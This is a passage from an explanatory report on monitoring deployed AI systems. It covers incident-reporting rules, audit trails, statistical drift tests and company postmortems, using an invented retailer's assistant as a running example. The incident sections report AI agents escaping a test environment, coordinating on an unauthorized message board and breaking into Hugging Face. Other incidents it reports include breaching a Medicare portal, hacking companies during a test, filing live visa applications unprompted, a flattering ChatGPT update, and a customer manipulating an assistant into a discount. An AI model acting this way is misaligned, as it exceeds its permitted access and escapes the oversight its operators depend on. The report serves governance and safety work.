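A larger problem for monitoring may be which models the laws cover. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that New York defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. A smaller model can still do harm if a company lets it browse the web and operate other software. Because developers can't observe how people use freely downloadable models, Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain from developer to deployer.

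Federal agencies have separate rules for their own use of AI. The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it afterwards and give people a way to appeal. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum doesn't require an agency to report each error to the public or a regulator. Its requirements for high-impact AI also depend on how an agency classifies each tool. The Department of Veterans Affairs treated its AI scribe as high-impact, but not the chat tools that staff used for similar notes.

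Two of the retailer's invented cases make the gap clear. In one, the assistant made up a refund policy and 31 customers lost $1,240 between them. In the other, a customer talked the assistant into 40% off. Nobody would have to report either case under these rules as it stands:

| Rule | Who has the duty | When a similar case would become reportable |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A high-risk system contributes to serious harm, such as large-scale discrimination in hiring |
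| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The model contributes to serious harm, such as a death |
| SB 53 and, from January 2027, the RAISE Act | Frontier developers | The event meets the narrow test of injury or catastrophic risk |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Not as a single case; the agency must monitor high-impact AI |
| State data-breach laws | Companies that hold personal data | The trick exposes the kinds of personal data that the state protects |

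The retailer may still owe the 31 customers their money under consumer law. It just doesn't have to tell an AI regulator about them.

### The breach of Hugging Face

A much more serious event shows how uncertain these thresholds are. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

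OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach. California officials said it did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under the state's AI safety law, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the think tank GovAI. The fourth item in the law's definition of a reportable incident comes closest, but it requires both deception of the developer and a materially greater catastrophic risk. California still sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported.

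It is also unclear whether EU law required a report. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and arguably did no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises doubt about whether the Act covers a model that misbehaves during a developer's own tests.

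The EU AI Office has acted while lawyers still disagree. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the Office judged the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them requests for information on security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

OpenAI did not formally report another event, which outside researchers made public. They said its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had performed harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the attempted exploit. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) suggests that the company may read "serious incident" narrowly. It is unclear from the available facts whether OpenAI should have reported the event. But a duty to report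 has an effect only if the company notices the event and accepts the outsiders' account of it.

### Voluntary reporting of control incidents

In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains their central term, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not they harm outsiders. The breach of Hugging Face fits this description. So does a case in which an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when its practice form failed to load.

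Under the practices, developers should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause. They should also strengthen their controls before restarting the system. They can share reports of incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

Even these broader terms leave out the retailer's two cases. A false refund policy is wrong content, not an agent exceeding its limits. The customer who tricks the assistant into a discount is an adversary, and under the practices, an incident caused primarily by an adversary's instructions is not a control incident. This exclusion makes sense for people who study control, because a model that obeys a fraudster needs a different fix from one that exceeds its limits unprompted. But a retailer that copied the form for its own log would have no place to record most misuse of its assistant.

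The White House's AI task force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and has put a defence official in charge of designing the process. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report escapes by AI systems. They report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. They also report that Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after a newspaper asked.

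### Whether companies should have to report more

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and what models do during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious events, better ways to trace an agent to its operator, and rules on which data developers must keep. Developers would have to plan fixes, regulators would check that developers had made them, and the lessons would be shared across the industry. To encourage candour, GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it reports.

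Near misses offer many more cases to learn from, and developers can act on them before anyone gets hurt. But reporting them takes work, and regulators could receive too many reports. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 companies like the retailer each sent a regulator 20 near misses a month. At half an hour per report, the regulator would need about 60 full-time staff just to read them, and a report of a dangerous new failure might wait behind hundreds about return deadlines. The number of reports would be far higher if every false answer that did no harm counted as a near miss.

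The risk of over-reporting is a good argument against imposing the rule on every deployer, but GovAI's proposal concerns frontier developers. They are few and have large staffs, so they could report escapes from test environments without overwhelming anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, discusses both thresholds for mandatory reporting and voluntary channels. Combining them seems the best way to address over-reporting, with mandatory reports for severe events and a simple optional form for the rest.

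Confidentiality is a more difficult objection. Hoefer notes that a candid report may reveal what engineers knew, when they knew it and which safeguards failed. The report would be as useful to an injured person's lawyer as to a safety researcher, and it might also teach an attacker how to repeat the incident. A company that expects a lawsuit will write as little as it can, and Matias and Zhang believe that the RAISE Act already gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting.

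Aviation reduces the fear of reporting by keeping reports away from the regulator. TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* describes how pilots' reports go to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration, and staff remove identifying details before anyone else sees them. AI developers would gain less from the same arrangement. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so an account of 700 agents attacking another firm would identify the developer even without its name.

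IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests legal protection for developers that take part in a reporting scheme. With that protection, a developer could report its own negligence and escape the consequences. A narrower version would stop courts from using the report itself as evidence of fault, but the developer would remain liable to victims for the event, and investigators could still examine its original logs.

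Independent investigation is the hardest part to replace with voluntary effort. GovAI says that the limited investigations after incidents such as the Hugging Face breach produced concrete lessons but were too narrow to answer some important questions. A developer that chooses its investigator can also choose what the investigator sees. Compulsory investigations would cost money and expose trade secrets, so they should be reserved for the worst cases and carried out under a duty of confidentiality, but they should not be ruled out altogether.

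None of this would give the retailer a better picture of ordinary confabulation. It could get that picture at lower cost by agreeing with other shops to share monthly counts of confirmed false answers, sorted by cause and system version, and the number of answers each shop had checked. Thirty shops that rent the same model might each see two odd errors about warranties and dismiss them, while their combined counts would show 60 such errors.

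## Tracking changes to the system and their effects

Suppose the retailer's reviewers find that 2% of a random sample of answers were false in October and 3% in November. To fix the problem, the retailer has to work out why the rate rose. The retailer may have edited a prompt, the developer may have altered the model, customers may have asked harder questions, or the difference may be due to chance.

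### What can change

| What changes | Who changes it | Example | How the retailer finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Developer, or the retailer when it picks a new one | The developer retires an old model and the retailer moves to its successor | Release notes and the version name |
| System prompt | Retailer | A new line tells the assistant to be brief | Its own records |
| Retrieved documents | Retailer's staff | Someone edits the returns page | The page's edit history |
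| Tools (other software the assistant can operate) | Retailer or a supplier | The order system starts to write dates in a different format | A notice from the supplier, if it sends one |
| Filters | Developer or retailer | A stricter filter blocks questions about kitchen knives | A jump in blocked messages |
| Settings | Retailer, though the developer sets the defaults | A higher temperature makes the model's choice of words more random | A saved copy of the settings |
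| Serving software and hardware | Developer or hosting company | The host compresses the model to save money | Usually only by testing |
| Users | Nobody in particular | A sale brings in customers who have never shopped there | The mix of topics in the log |
| The world | Nobody the retailer controls | A manufacturer recalls a kettle | News and suppliers |

The retailer should give a new version number to every new combination of model, prompt, documents, tools, filters and settings, because several of these may change in the same week. If it numbers only the models, two quite different assistants can have the same version number.

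### Changes in the questions or the measurement

The confabulation rate can rise even when the system stays the same. Suppose 6% of the assistant's answers about returns are false, but only 1% of its other answers are. In October, 20% of questions are about returns, so the overall rate is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%. A sale that month leads to more returns, and 40% of November's questions are about them, so the rate rises to 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 1% = 3%.

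To check for this, the retailer can recalculate November's rate using October's mix of questions. Here it gets 2% again, which means the assistant is as reliable on each topic as before. Customers still received more false answers, so the retailer has good reason to improve its answers about returns, but restoring last month's prompt would not help.

The measurement can change too. A new reviewer may be stricter, the retailer may rewrite its rule for unclear cases, or the developer of the automated judge may update it. The retailer can detect such changes by keeping a few hundred old answers with settled labels and having its current reviewers and judge label them again. The answers are the same, so any consistent difference in the labels must come from the people or software doing the labelling.

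Counts of user reports are particularly easy to misread. Suppose the retailer introduces a new model and a better feedback form on the same day, and true reports of false answers rise from 200 to 300 a month. The new model may have raised the confabulation rate from 2% to 3%. Or the rate may still be 2%, and the form may have raised the share of customers who report the errors they notice from 4% to 6%. If customers notice a quarter of errors, either change alone would produce 300 reports.

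Checking a random sample of answers can separate the two explanations, because it doesn't depend on the form. The retailer could also introduce the form a month after the model, or show it to a random half of the customers using each model, and then compare the two models among customers who see the same form. Even then, customers may notice the two models' errors at different rates.

### Change records and audit trails

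A change record is a dated entry saying what somebody altered in a system, who did it, why, and with what test results. The invented incident about a 90-day refund policy began with version 57 of the assistant, whose record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 57; live from 3 November 2026, 09:10; replaced version 56 |
| What changed | The system prompt no longer tells the assistant to ask which product the customer means. It now says to answer at once |
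| What stayed the same | Model, settings, filters, tools and search; help pages in the edition of 1 November |
| Reason | Customers complained about too many questions |
| Author and approver | A conversation designer; the head of online sales |
| Tests | 200 standard questions, with no new errors. None asked about returning a product without naming it |
| Release | All customers at once |
| Way back | Restore the prompt from version 56 |

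*All details are invented.*

The entry for tests would have helped the approver most. The word "passed" alone would have hidden the fact that nobody had tested the kind of question the change affected. The list of what stayed the same is also useful because it lets an investigator rule out a new model as the cause within a minute.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a fuller version of this, covering a model's whole life from its training data to its incidents. In its audit trail, software automatically records technical events, such as a test run, a release or a new prompt. People record decisions: approvals, waivers that allow an exception to the rules for a limited time or purpose, and formal statements, for example that a dataset's licence permits its use. Every entry has a time, an author and the identifiers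 of the model, dataset or deployment concerned, so an investigator can find all the entries about one version.

Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The complaint arrives months later, when the facts about the assistant may be scattered over configuration files, test software and emails. To find out which system told the retailer's customer about a 90-day guarantee on 4 November, an investigator with a good trail could work as follows:

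1. Find the answer in the conversation log and read the version number stored with it. The time of the answer is not enough, because two versions may have been running at once.
2. Look up version 57 and retrieve the model name, prompt, settings and help pages it used.
3. Compare them with version 56 to see what was new.
4. Read the approval and any waivers, and check whether the release was meant to reach this customer.
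5. Put the customer's question to both versions many times, if both still run, and compare how often each gives the false answer.

The trail also has to be trustworthy, since the person who approved version 57 may regret it and try to change the record. Ojewale and colleagues link the entries with hashes, the short codes mentioned earlier. Each entry contains a hash computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash. If somebody rewrites the approval for version 57, the hash will no longer match the entry, and an auditor who recalculates the hashes will see where the chain breaks.

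A hash chain alone won't stop someone who controls the whole log from tampering with it, because they can recalculate every later hash or delete the latest entries. The retailer can guard against this by depositing the newest hash with an outsider each day, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest external timestamping services. Even so, the chain can only show that nobody altered an entry after it was written, not whether the entry was true.

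Audit trails have other limits. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events but not their causes, which is why the fifth step above matters. A busy system can also generate millions of entries, and storing conversations in the trail would create a second collection of private data. They prefer to store hashes and redacted summaries that point to a better-protected log. They have published working software to demonstrate the idea, but leave for future research how people use such trails and whether the trails change anyone's behaviour.

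The retailer can't record in its trail what it never learns about the developer's side. Ojewale and colleagues propose that companies exchange signed references to entries in each other's trails, without disclosing the underlying data. If the developer doesn't offer such references, the retailer can still file the developer's release notes and notices by date.

### Staged release and rollback

Version 57 went to every customer at once, and at least 412 of them received the false guarantee. If the retailer had first released the version to a random 5% of customers, a group engineers call a canary, about 21 would have received the guarantee over the same 13 days. But the first complaint might have taken much longer to arrive, because far fewer customers would have been affected. A canary release therefore works best if reviewers check more of the new version's answers instead of waiting for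 complaints.

Staged release also gives the retailer a fair comparison. Customers on the old and new versions shop during the same sale and read the same news, so a difference between the two groups is much easier to attribute to the new version than a difference between October and November. The retailer should assign customers at random and keep each customer on one version. If it switches versions partway through a conversation, it can't tell which version caused a complaint about that conversation.

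Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is possible only if the retailer has kept every part of that version and the developer still offers the old model. It can also cause new errors. If the retailer shortened its return period last week, restoring last month's help pages would bring back the old deadline. Rollback also can't undo what the assistant has already told customers. Practising a rollback and deciding who may order one at night are both worth doing before one is needed.

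### Different answers and lost ability

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which many people misread that year, compared the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March and June 2023. When asked whether numbers were prime, the March version was right 84.0% of the time and the June version 51.1%. The average reply also shrank from 638 characters to four, even though the prompt asked the model to think step by step. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the same questions.

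Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had lost ability. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to the study's first version, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always replied "prime" would have scored 100%. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version still mostly guessed "prime" and the June version mostly guessed "composite". The study's first version had also marked code as wrong if the model added anything around it, without checking whether the code worked. The critics concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence it had lost capability.

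The accuracy figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised version with 500 primes and 500 composites, and they only partly support the critics. The June version did call nearly every number composite. But the March version recognised about 70% of the composites as well as 98% of the primes, so it wasn't always guessing "prime". The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. The critics used composites with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites in the range, and a model can spot many of those because they are even or end in 5.

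The critics stressed that a change in behaviour can still break a product. If the retailer's software reads the number of days from the assistant's reply, it will fail when a new model writes "one month", even though that answer is just as good. The study provides no evidence about secret changes, because OpenAI had openly released the two versions under different dates.

### Testing whether the model is still the same

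Version pinning, which means asking the developer for one named version instead of the newest, prevents planned upgrades from arriving unannounced. This protection is temporary because developers retire old versions. In 2023, OpenAI kept versions labelled by date for only a few months. The serving software can also change while the version name stays the same.

The retailer can run its own check by sending a fixed set of questions every day and comparing the answers with the correct ones. A set of 100 questions will reveal a serious fault, but not a small one. Statistical tests can detect smaller changes because they compare all the outputs, not just the number of correct answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one that works like this:

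1. Collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a trusted source, such as the original model or the same service last month. Collect as many from the service today.
2. Measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or piece of a word).
3. Calculate the distance between the two collections: average similarity within the old one + average similarity within the new one − 2 × average similarity between them.
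4. Shuffle the old and new answers together, split them at random and recalculate the distance. Repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the model has changed.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real change. With ten answers per prompt, this test had a median power of 77.4% for models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked. It was much weaker at detecting a mild form of compression that stores numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. Each check of a commercial service cost less than $1.

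An hourly check would still cost far more than many deployers want to pay. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with its log probabilities. These numbers show how likely the model considered each of the leading candidates for that token. They vary slightly from one request to the next, so the test compares averages. The team compared it with two alternatives on 290 altered versions of five small models:

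| Method | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions with known answers | 0.878 | $332 |
| The test by Gao and colleagues | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The detection score is the chance that the method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Gao's test did worse here than its power of 77.4% suggests, probably because many of the changes were tiny, down to a single step of extra training. A serious drawback of the cheap method is that it needs log probabilities, which were supplied by only 23% of the endpoints (addresses to which software sends requests) that responded on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models.

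A newer method needs only the words of the reply. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally starts its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, so either can appear, and even a tiny change to the model can make it choose the same one every time. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) searched for such prompts and found suitable ones for 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they tried. Their method sends five of these prompts three times each. With hourly checks, it achieved a detection score of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the best alternative that also used only the words scored 0.61.

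An operator that wanted to hide a change could defeat all these tests by recognising the test messages and sending them to the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* offers a method that avoids recognisable patterns. It compares the service with an authentic copy of the model that the tester runs, so it works only for models the tester can obtain.

### How often services change unannounced

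Tests on live services using these methods suggest that unannounced changes are common at some companies and rare at others. The log-probability team checked 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved models that anyone can download, which many companies host. The team asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius AI, said it regularly makes changes.

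The 37 suspected changes are unconfirmed, although the team set a high threshold for reporting one. The later study by some of the same researchers found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days. One matched a public changelog entry showing that the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Customers who didn't read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model by name while receiving responses from the new one.

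*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares a model's answers to 800 short requests every few hours. In tests, it immediately detected a different model, a newer version, new serving software and compression, but it took 18 hourly rounds to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025, the system monitored several companies that hosted the same model. The service run by the model's creator was completely stable, while nearly every check of one other host indicated a change. In December, the system flagged a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

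An alarm means that the outputs have changed, but not necessarily for the worse. In the Parasail case, the outputs were measurably different, but nobody established that they were worse. The retailer should therefore respond to an alarm by checking a fresh sample of answers, and should enter the alarm in its change record in case complaints follow.

The retailer should also run two sets of fixed prompts, one on the bare model and one on the complete assistant with its prompt and help pages. If only the assistant's answers change, the cause is probably on the retailer's side, so there is no point in calling the developer first.

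### How many answers it takes to detect a rise

To find out whether confabulation has really risen, the retailer has to check answers in both periods. For rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of answers it needs in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power. For a rise from 2% to 3%, the formula gives n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001, or about 3,800 answers in each period. Reviewers would need about 640 hours to check both sets at five minutes per answer.

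If the retailer checks only 500 answers a month, it has about a 17% chance of detecting the rise. Its monthly figures could look steady while customers received 10,000 more false answers every month. Larger changes can be detected with fewer checks, and about 1,140 answers in each period are enough for a rise from 2% to 4%. The retailer could also combine several months of checks before and after a release, but the longer it waits, the more other changes will affect the comparison.

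If the old version still runs, the retailer can reduce the number of answers to check by putting the same questions to both versions. Suppose both versions get the same 1.5% of questions wrong, only the old one gets another 0.5% wrong, and only the new one gets another 1.5% wrong. The error rates are again 2% and 3%, but the retailer now needs only about 1,570 questions, because errors that both versions make no longer add noise to the comparison. Reviewers would check about 3,100 answers instead of 7,600. The size of the reduction depends on how many errors the versions share, and the result applies only to questions like those the retailer replays.

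### Repeated checks and false alarms

Like the intervals for a single rate, the 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the retailer fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. If it runs a separate test every month for a year and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, assuming the tests are independent. Repeatedly testing a growing sample also raises the chance of a false alarm, to about 19% if a manager tests the running total ten times.

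Sequential tests allow the retailer to look after every answer. One kind works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. For a known starting rate of 2% and a feared rate of 3%, it goes like this:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. When a reviewer finds a false answer, multiply the score by 0.03/0.02 = 1.5. When an answer is correct, multiply it by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.
3. Raise the alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

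If the rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (0.97/0.98) = 1, so the bet breaks even on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the score has at most a one in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the retailer continues. If the rate has risen to 3%, the score tends to grow and reaches 20 after roughly 1,400 answers on average.

That number looks much better than 3,800, but the test assumes the starting rate is exactly 2%. If the rate had been 3% all along, the score would reach 20 even though nothing had changed. The retailer therefore needs a good estimate of the starting rate, or a sequential method that allows for uncertainty in that rate.

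*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) presents a similar test for detecting a rise in a deployed model's error rate. The chance that the test ever raises a false alarm stays below a level chosen in advance. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applies the betting idea to generated text, which is scored for whatever behaviour the auditor wants to watch.

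The same approach can monitor the automated judge, which may drift while the assistant stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares methods for telling judge drift from assistant drift. A rolling test that the paper calls the industry default raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of runs on two datasets in which nothing had drifted. Users of a dashboard built on that test would soon learn to ignore its alarms. The sequential test raised false alarms in about 3% of runs and detected 83% to 100% of the real drifts, depending on the kind of drift and the dataset.

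### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Companies' own accounts show how these methods can fail in practice. The companies chose what to disclose, but their accounts include dates and admissions that outsiders could not have supplied.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the excessively flattering version of ChatGPT mentioned earlier. The update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes, including a new training signal from users' ratings, may together have weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

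Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests, had expert staff try the model and gave it to a small number of users. The test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, so OpenAI had to weigh the good results against the experts' vague concerns. It relied on the results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

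The trial with users was weaker evidence than it appeared because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of rating OpenAI had just used to train the model. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model that flatters more will do well in such a trial. A retailer that tunes its assistant on customer ratings needs another measure, such as whether its answers are correct, to decide whether the new version is better.

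OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so many people were exposed despite the quick response.

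OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. A company whose product relied on ChatGPT's usual manner would have had no release note to help it understand its customers' complaints. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle changes, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block its release even when its metrics are good, and to offer some models to volunteers before general release.

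### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In the summer of 2025, some of Claude's answers became worse although Anthropic had not replaced the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the problem to three faults in its serving systems:

| Fault | Began | What happened | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August | Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer texts | 4 September |
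| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Faulty choice of words | Late August | New code exposed an old compiler bug that could remove the most likely next token from consideration | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model |

At first, the misdirected requests made up only 0.8% of Sonnet 4's traffic. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers sent many more to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people were affected repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

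Anthropic releases changes to canary groups first, but its evaluations missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Assuming requests were independent, with 0.8% of them misdirected, a run of 100 test questions would have had only a 55% chance of including at least one. Even if one had appeared, a single odd answer would have been weak evidence of a fault.

Users noticed the problem before tests detected it. They began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones until late that month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. A chart of complaints with every change marked on it would have made the coincidence hard to miss, although undoing that change would only have reduced the problem, because the fault dated from 5 August. Privacy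 rules slowed the investigation further, since engineers had limited access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

The compiler bug shows why a change record should include reasons. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem. Engineers removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug.

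Pinning the model version would not have protected the retailer, because the faults were in the software around the model. The platform through which it accessed the model would have mattered much more. The misdirected requests barely affected customers who used Claude through Google Cloud, and on Amazon Bedrock the share of requests misdirected peaked at 0.18%. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its public status page, marks the incident as resolved on 17 September, although according to the postmortem the fix for the misdirected requests was still being rolled out to Bedrock.

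### Claude Code in spring 2026

After these faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality checks on its live systems. Half a year later, users again complained for weeks before the company found the causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, this time in the product built around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program seem frozen. It told users about the change, and reversed it on 7 April after they said they preferred better answers.
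- On 26 March, it tried to save time by deleting old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words. It removed the line on 20 April.

The overlapping changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline. The bug had passed code reviews by people and software, and several kinds of automated tests. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company.

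The prompt change had also passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found its effect later by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. The retailer could test its own prompt in the same way, although it would need a large set of questions to detect a drop that small.

Anthropic's API was unaffected throughout, so tests that send fixed prompts straight to the model would have missed the problem, while anyone testing the complete product might have noticed it. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and has made such changes easier to review and audit. For any change that might make answers worse, it plans a gradual release and a waiting period for problems to appear. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers get.

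## What monitoring evidence tells a risk manager

The retailer's risk manager has to use complaints, sampled answers, classifier flags, log entries and change records to decide what to do about the assistant. The manager can easily rely on one kind of evidence for a question that requires another.

| Question | Most useful evidence | What that evidence can't show |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a false answer? | A random sample of answers, checked against their sources | The frequency of very rare falsehoods, or the rate after the next change |
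| How likely is misuse? | Classifier flags, account histories and tips from outsiders | How much misuse nobody flagged or reported |
| How severe is the harm? | Complaints and the incident log, joined to refund and payment records | The losses of customers who never learned that an answer was false |
| What caused a failure? | The change record, the stored conversation, and a replay of the question on two versions | Why the developer's model behaves as it does |
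| Does a control work? | Samples from customers with and without the control, assigned at random | Whether it will work on new questions, or on people who adapt to it |
| Should the assistant stay in service? | All of the above, plus the error rate of whatever would replace it | How much harm the retailer ought to accept |

Risk managers can easily forget to measure the alternative. If the retailer switched the assistant off, staff would answer the questions, sometimes wrongly. Suppose staff give a false answer 4% of the time and the assistant 3% (both figures are invented). Withdrawing the assistant would then increase false answers, though it might still reduce harm if the staff's mistakes were less serious. The retailer can compare the two by checking a sample of staff replies under the same rules it uses for the assistant's.

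### The argument that monitoring lowers risk

Organisations pay for monitoring because they expect it to reduce harm. That expectation depends on four premises:

1. Harmful answers leave a trace that the deployer can see.
2. The traces support sound conclusions about how often and how badly the system fails.
3. The deployer can find the cause.
4. Somebody acts in time to prevent further harm.

If monitoring fails at any step, the organisation has records but no benefit. If each of the four steps succeeded for 80% of the faults that reached it (an invented figure), monitoring would stop only 41% of all faults.

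Two reviews published in 2026 bear on all four premises. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, gathered the views of practitioners for NIST, which published the work in March as AI 800-4. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. They put total attendance at over 250, although their figures for the three workshops add up to 216. They sorted monitoring into six categories:

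- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and its output is of high quality
- security: whether the system is open to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether the system follows laws, standards and directives
- large-scale impacts: whether the system promotes human flourishing.

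Confabulation belongs mainly under functionality and human factors, and misuse under security. Rao and colleagues documented what practitioners find difficult, but did not measure how common each difficulty is.

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources in November for *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. Of these, 37 were academic publications and 57 were grey literature, meaning material not formally published as research, such as preprints and vendors' websites. The review covers all kinds of machine learning, and 50 of the sources deal with generative AI.

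Some harmful answers never enter the deployer's records. One participant in NIST's workshops complained of not knowing who was using which systems, including on personal devices. If a store employee drafts replies with a private chatbot account, the retailer has no log to sample. Participants also reported trouble with logs scattered across separate systems. Even approved tools can produce text that nobody can later identify as AI-written, as with the clinical notes at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

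The retailer stores every answer its own assistant gives, so a reviewer can find false ones even if no customer complains. If the search tool, the model service and the order system all recorded the same number for each request, an investigator could join their logs. The consequences of an answer are much harder to see, because a customer who loses money on a kettle and then shops elsewhere leaves no record of the loss. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes a similar split in medicine, where developers track drift and stability while the organisations that adopt a tool watch its safety in use. Developers and adopters each hold data that the other may never see.

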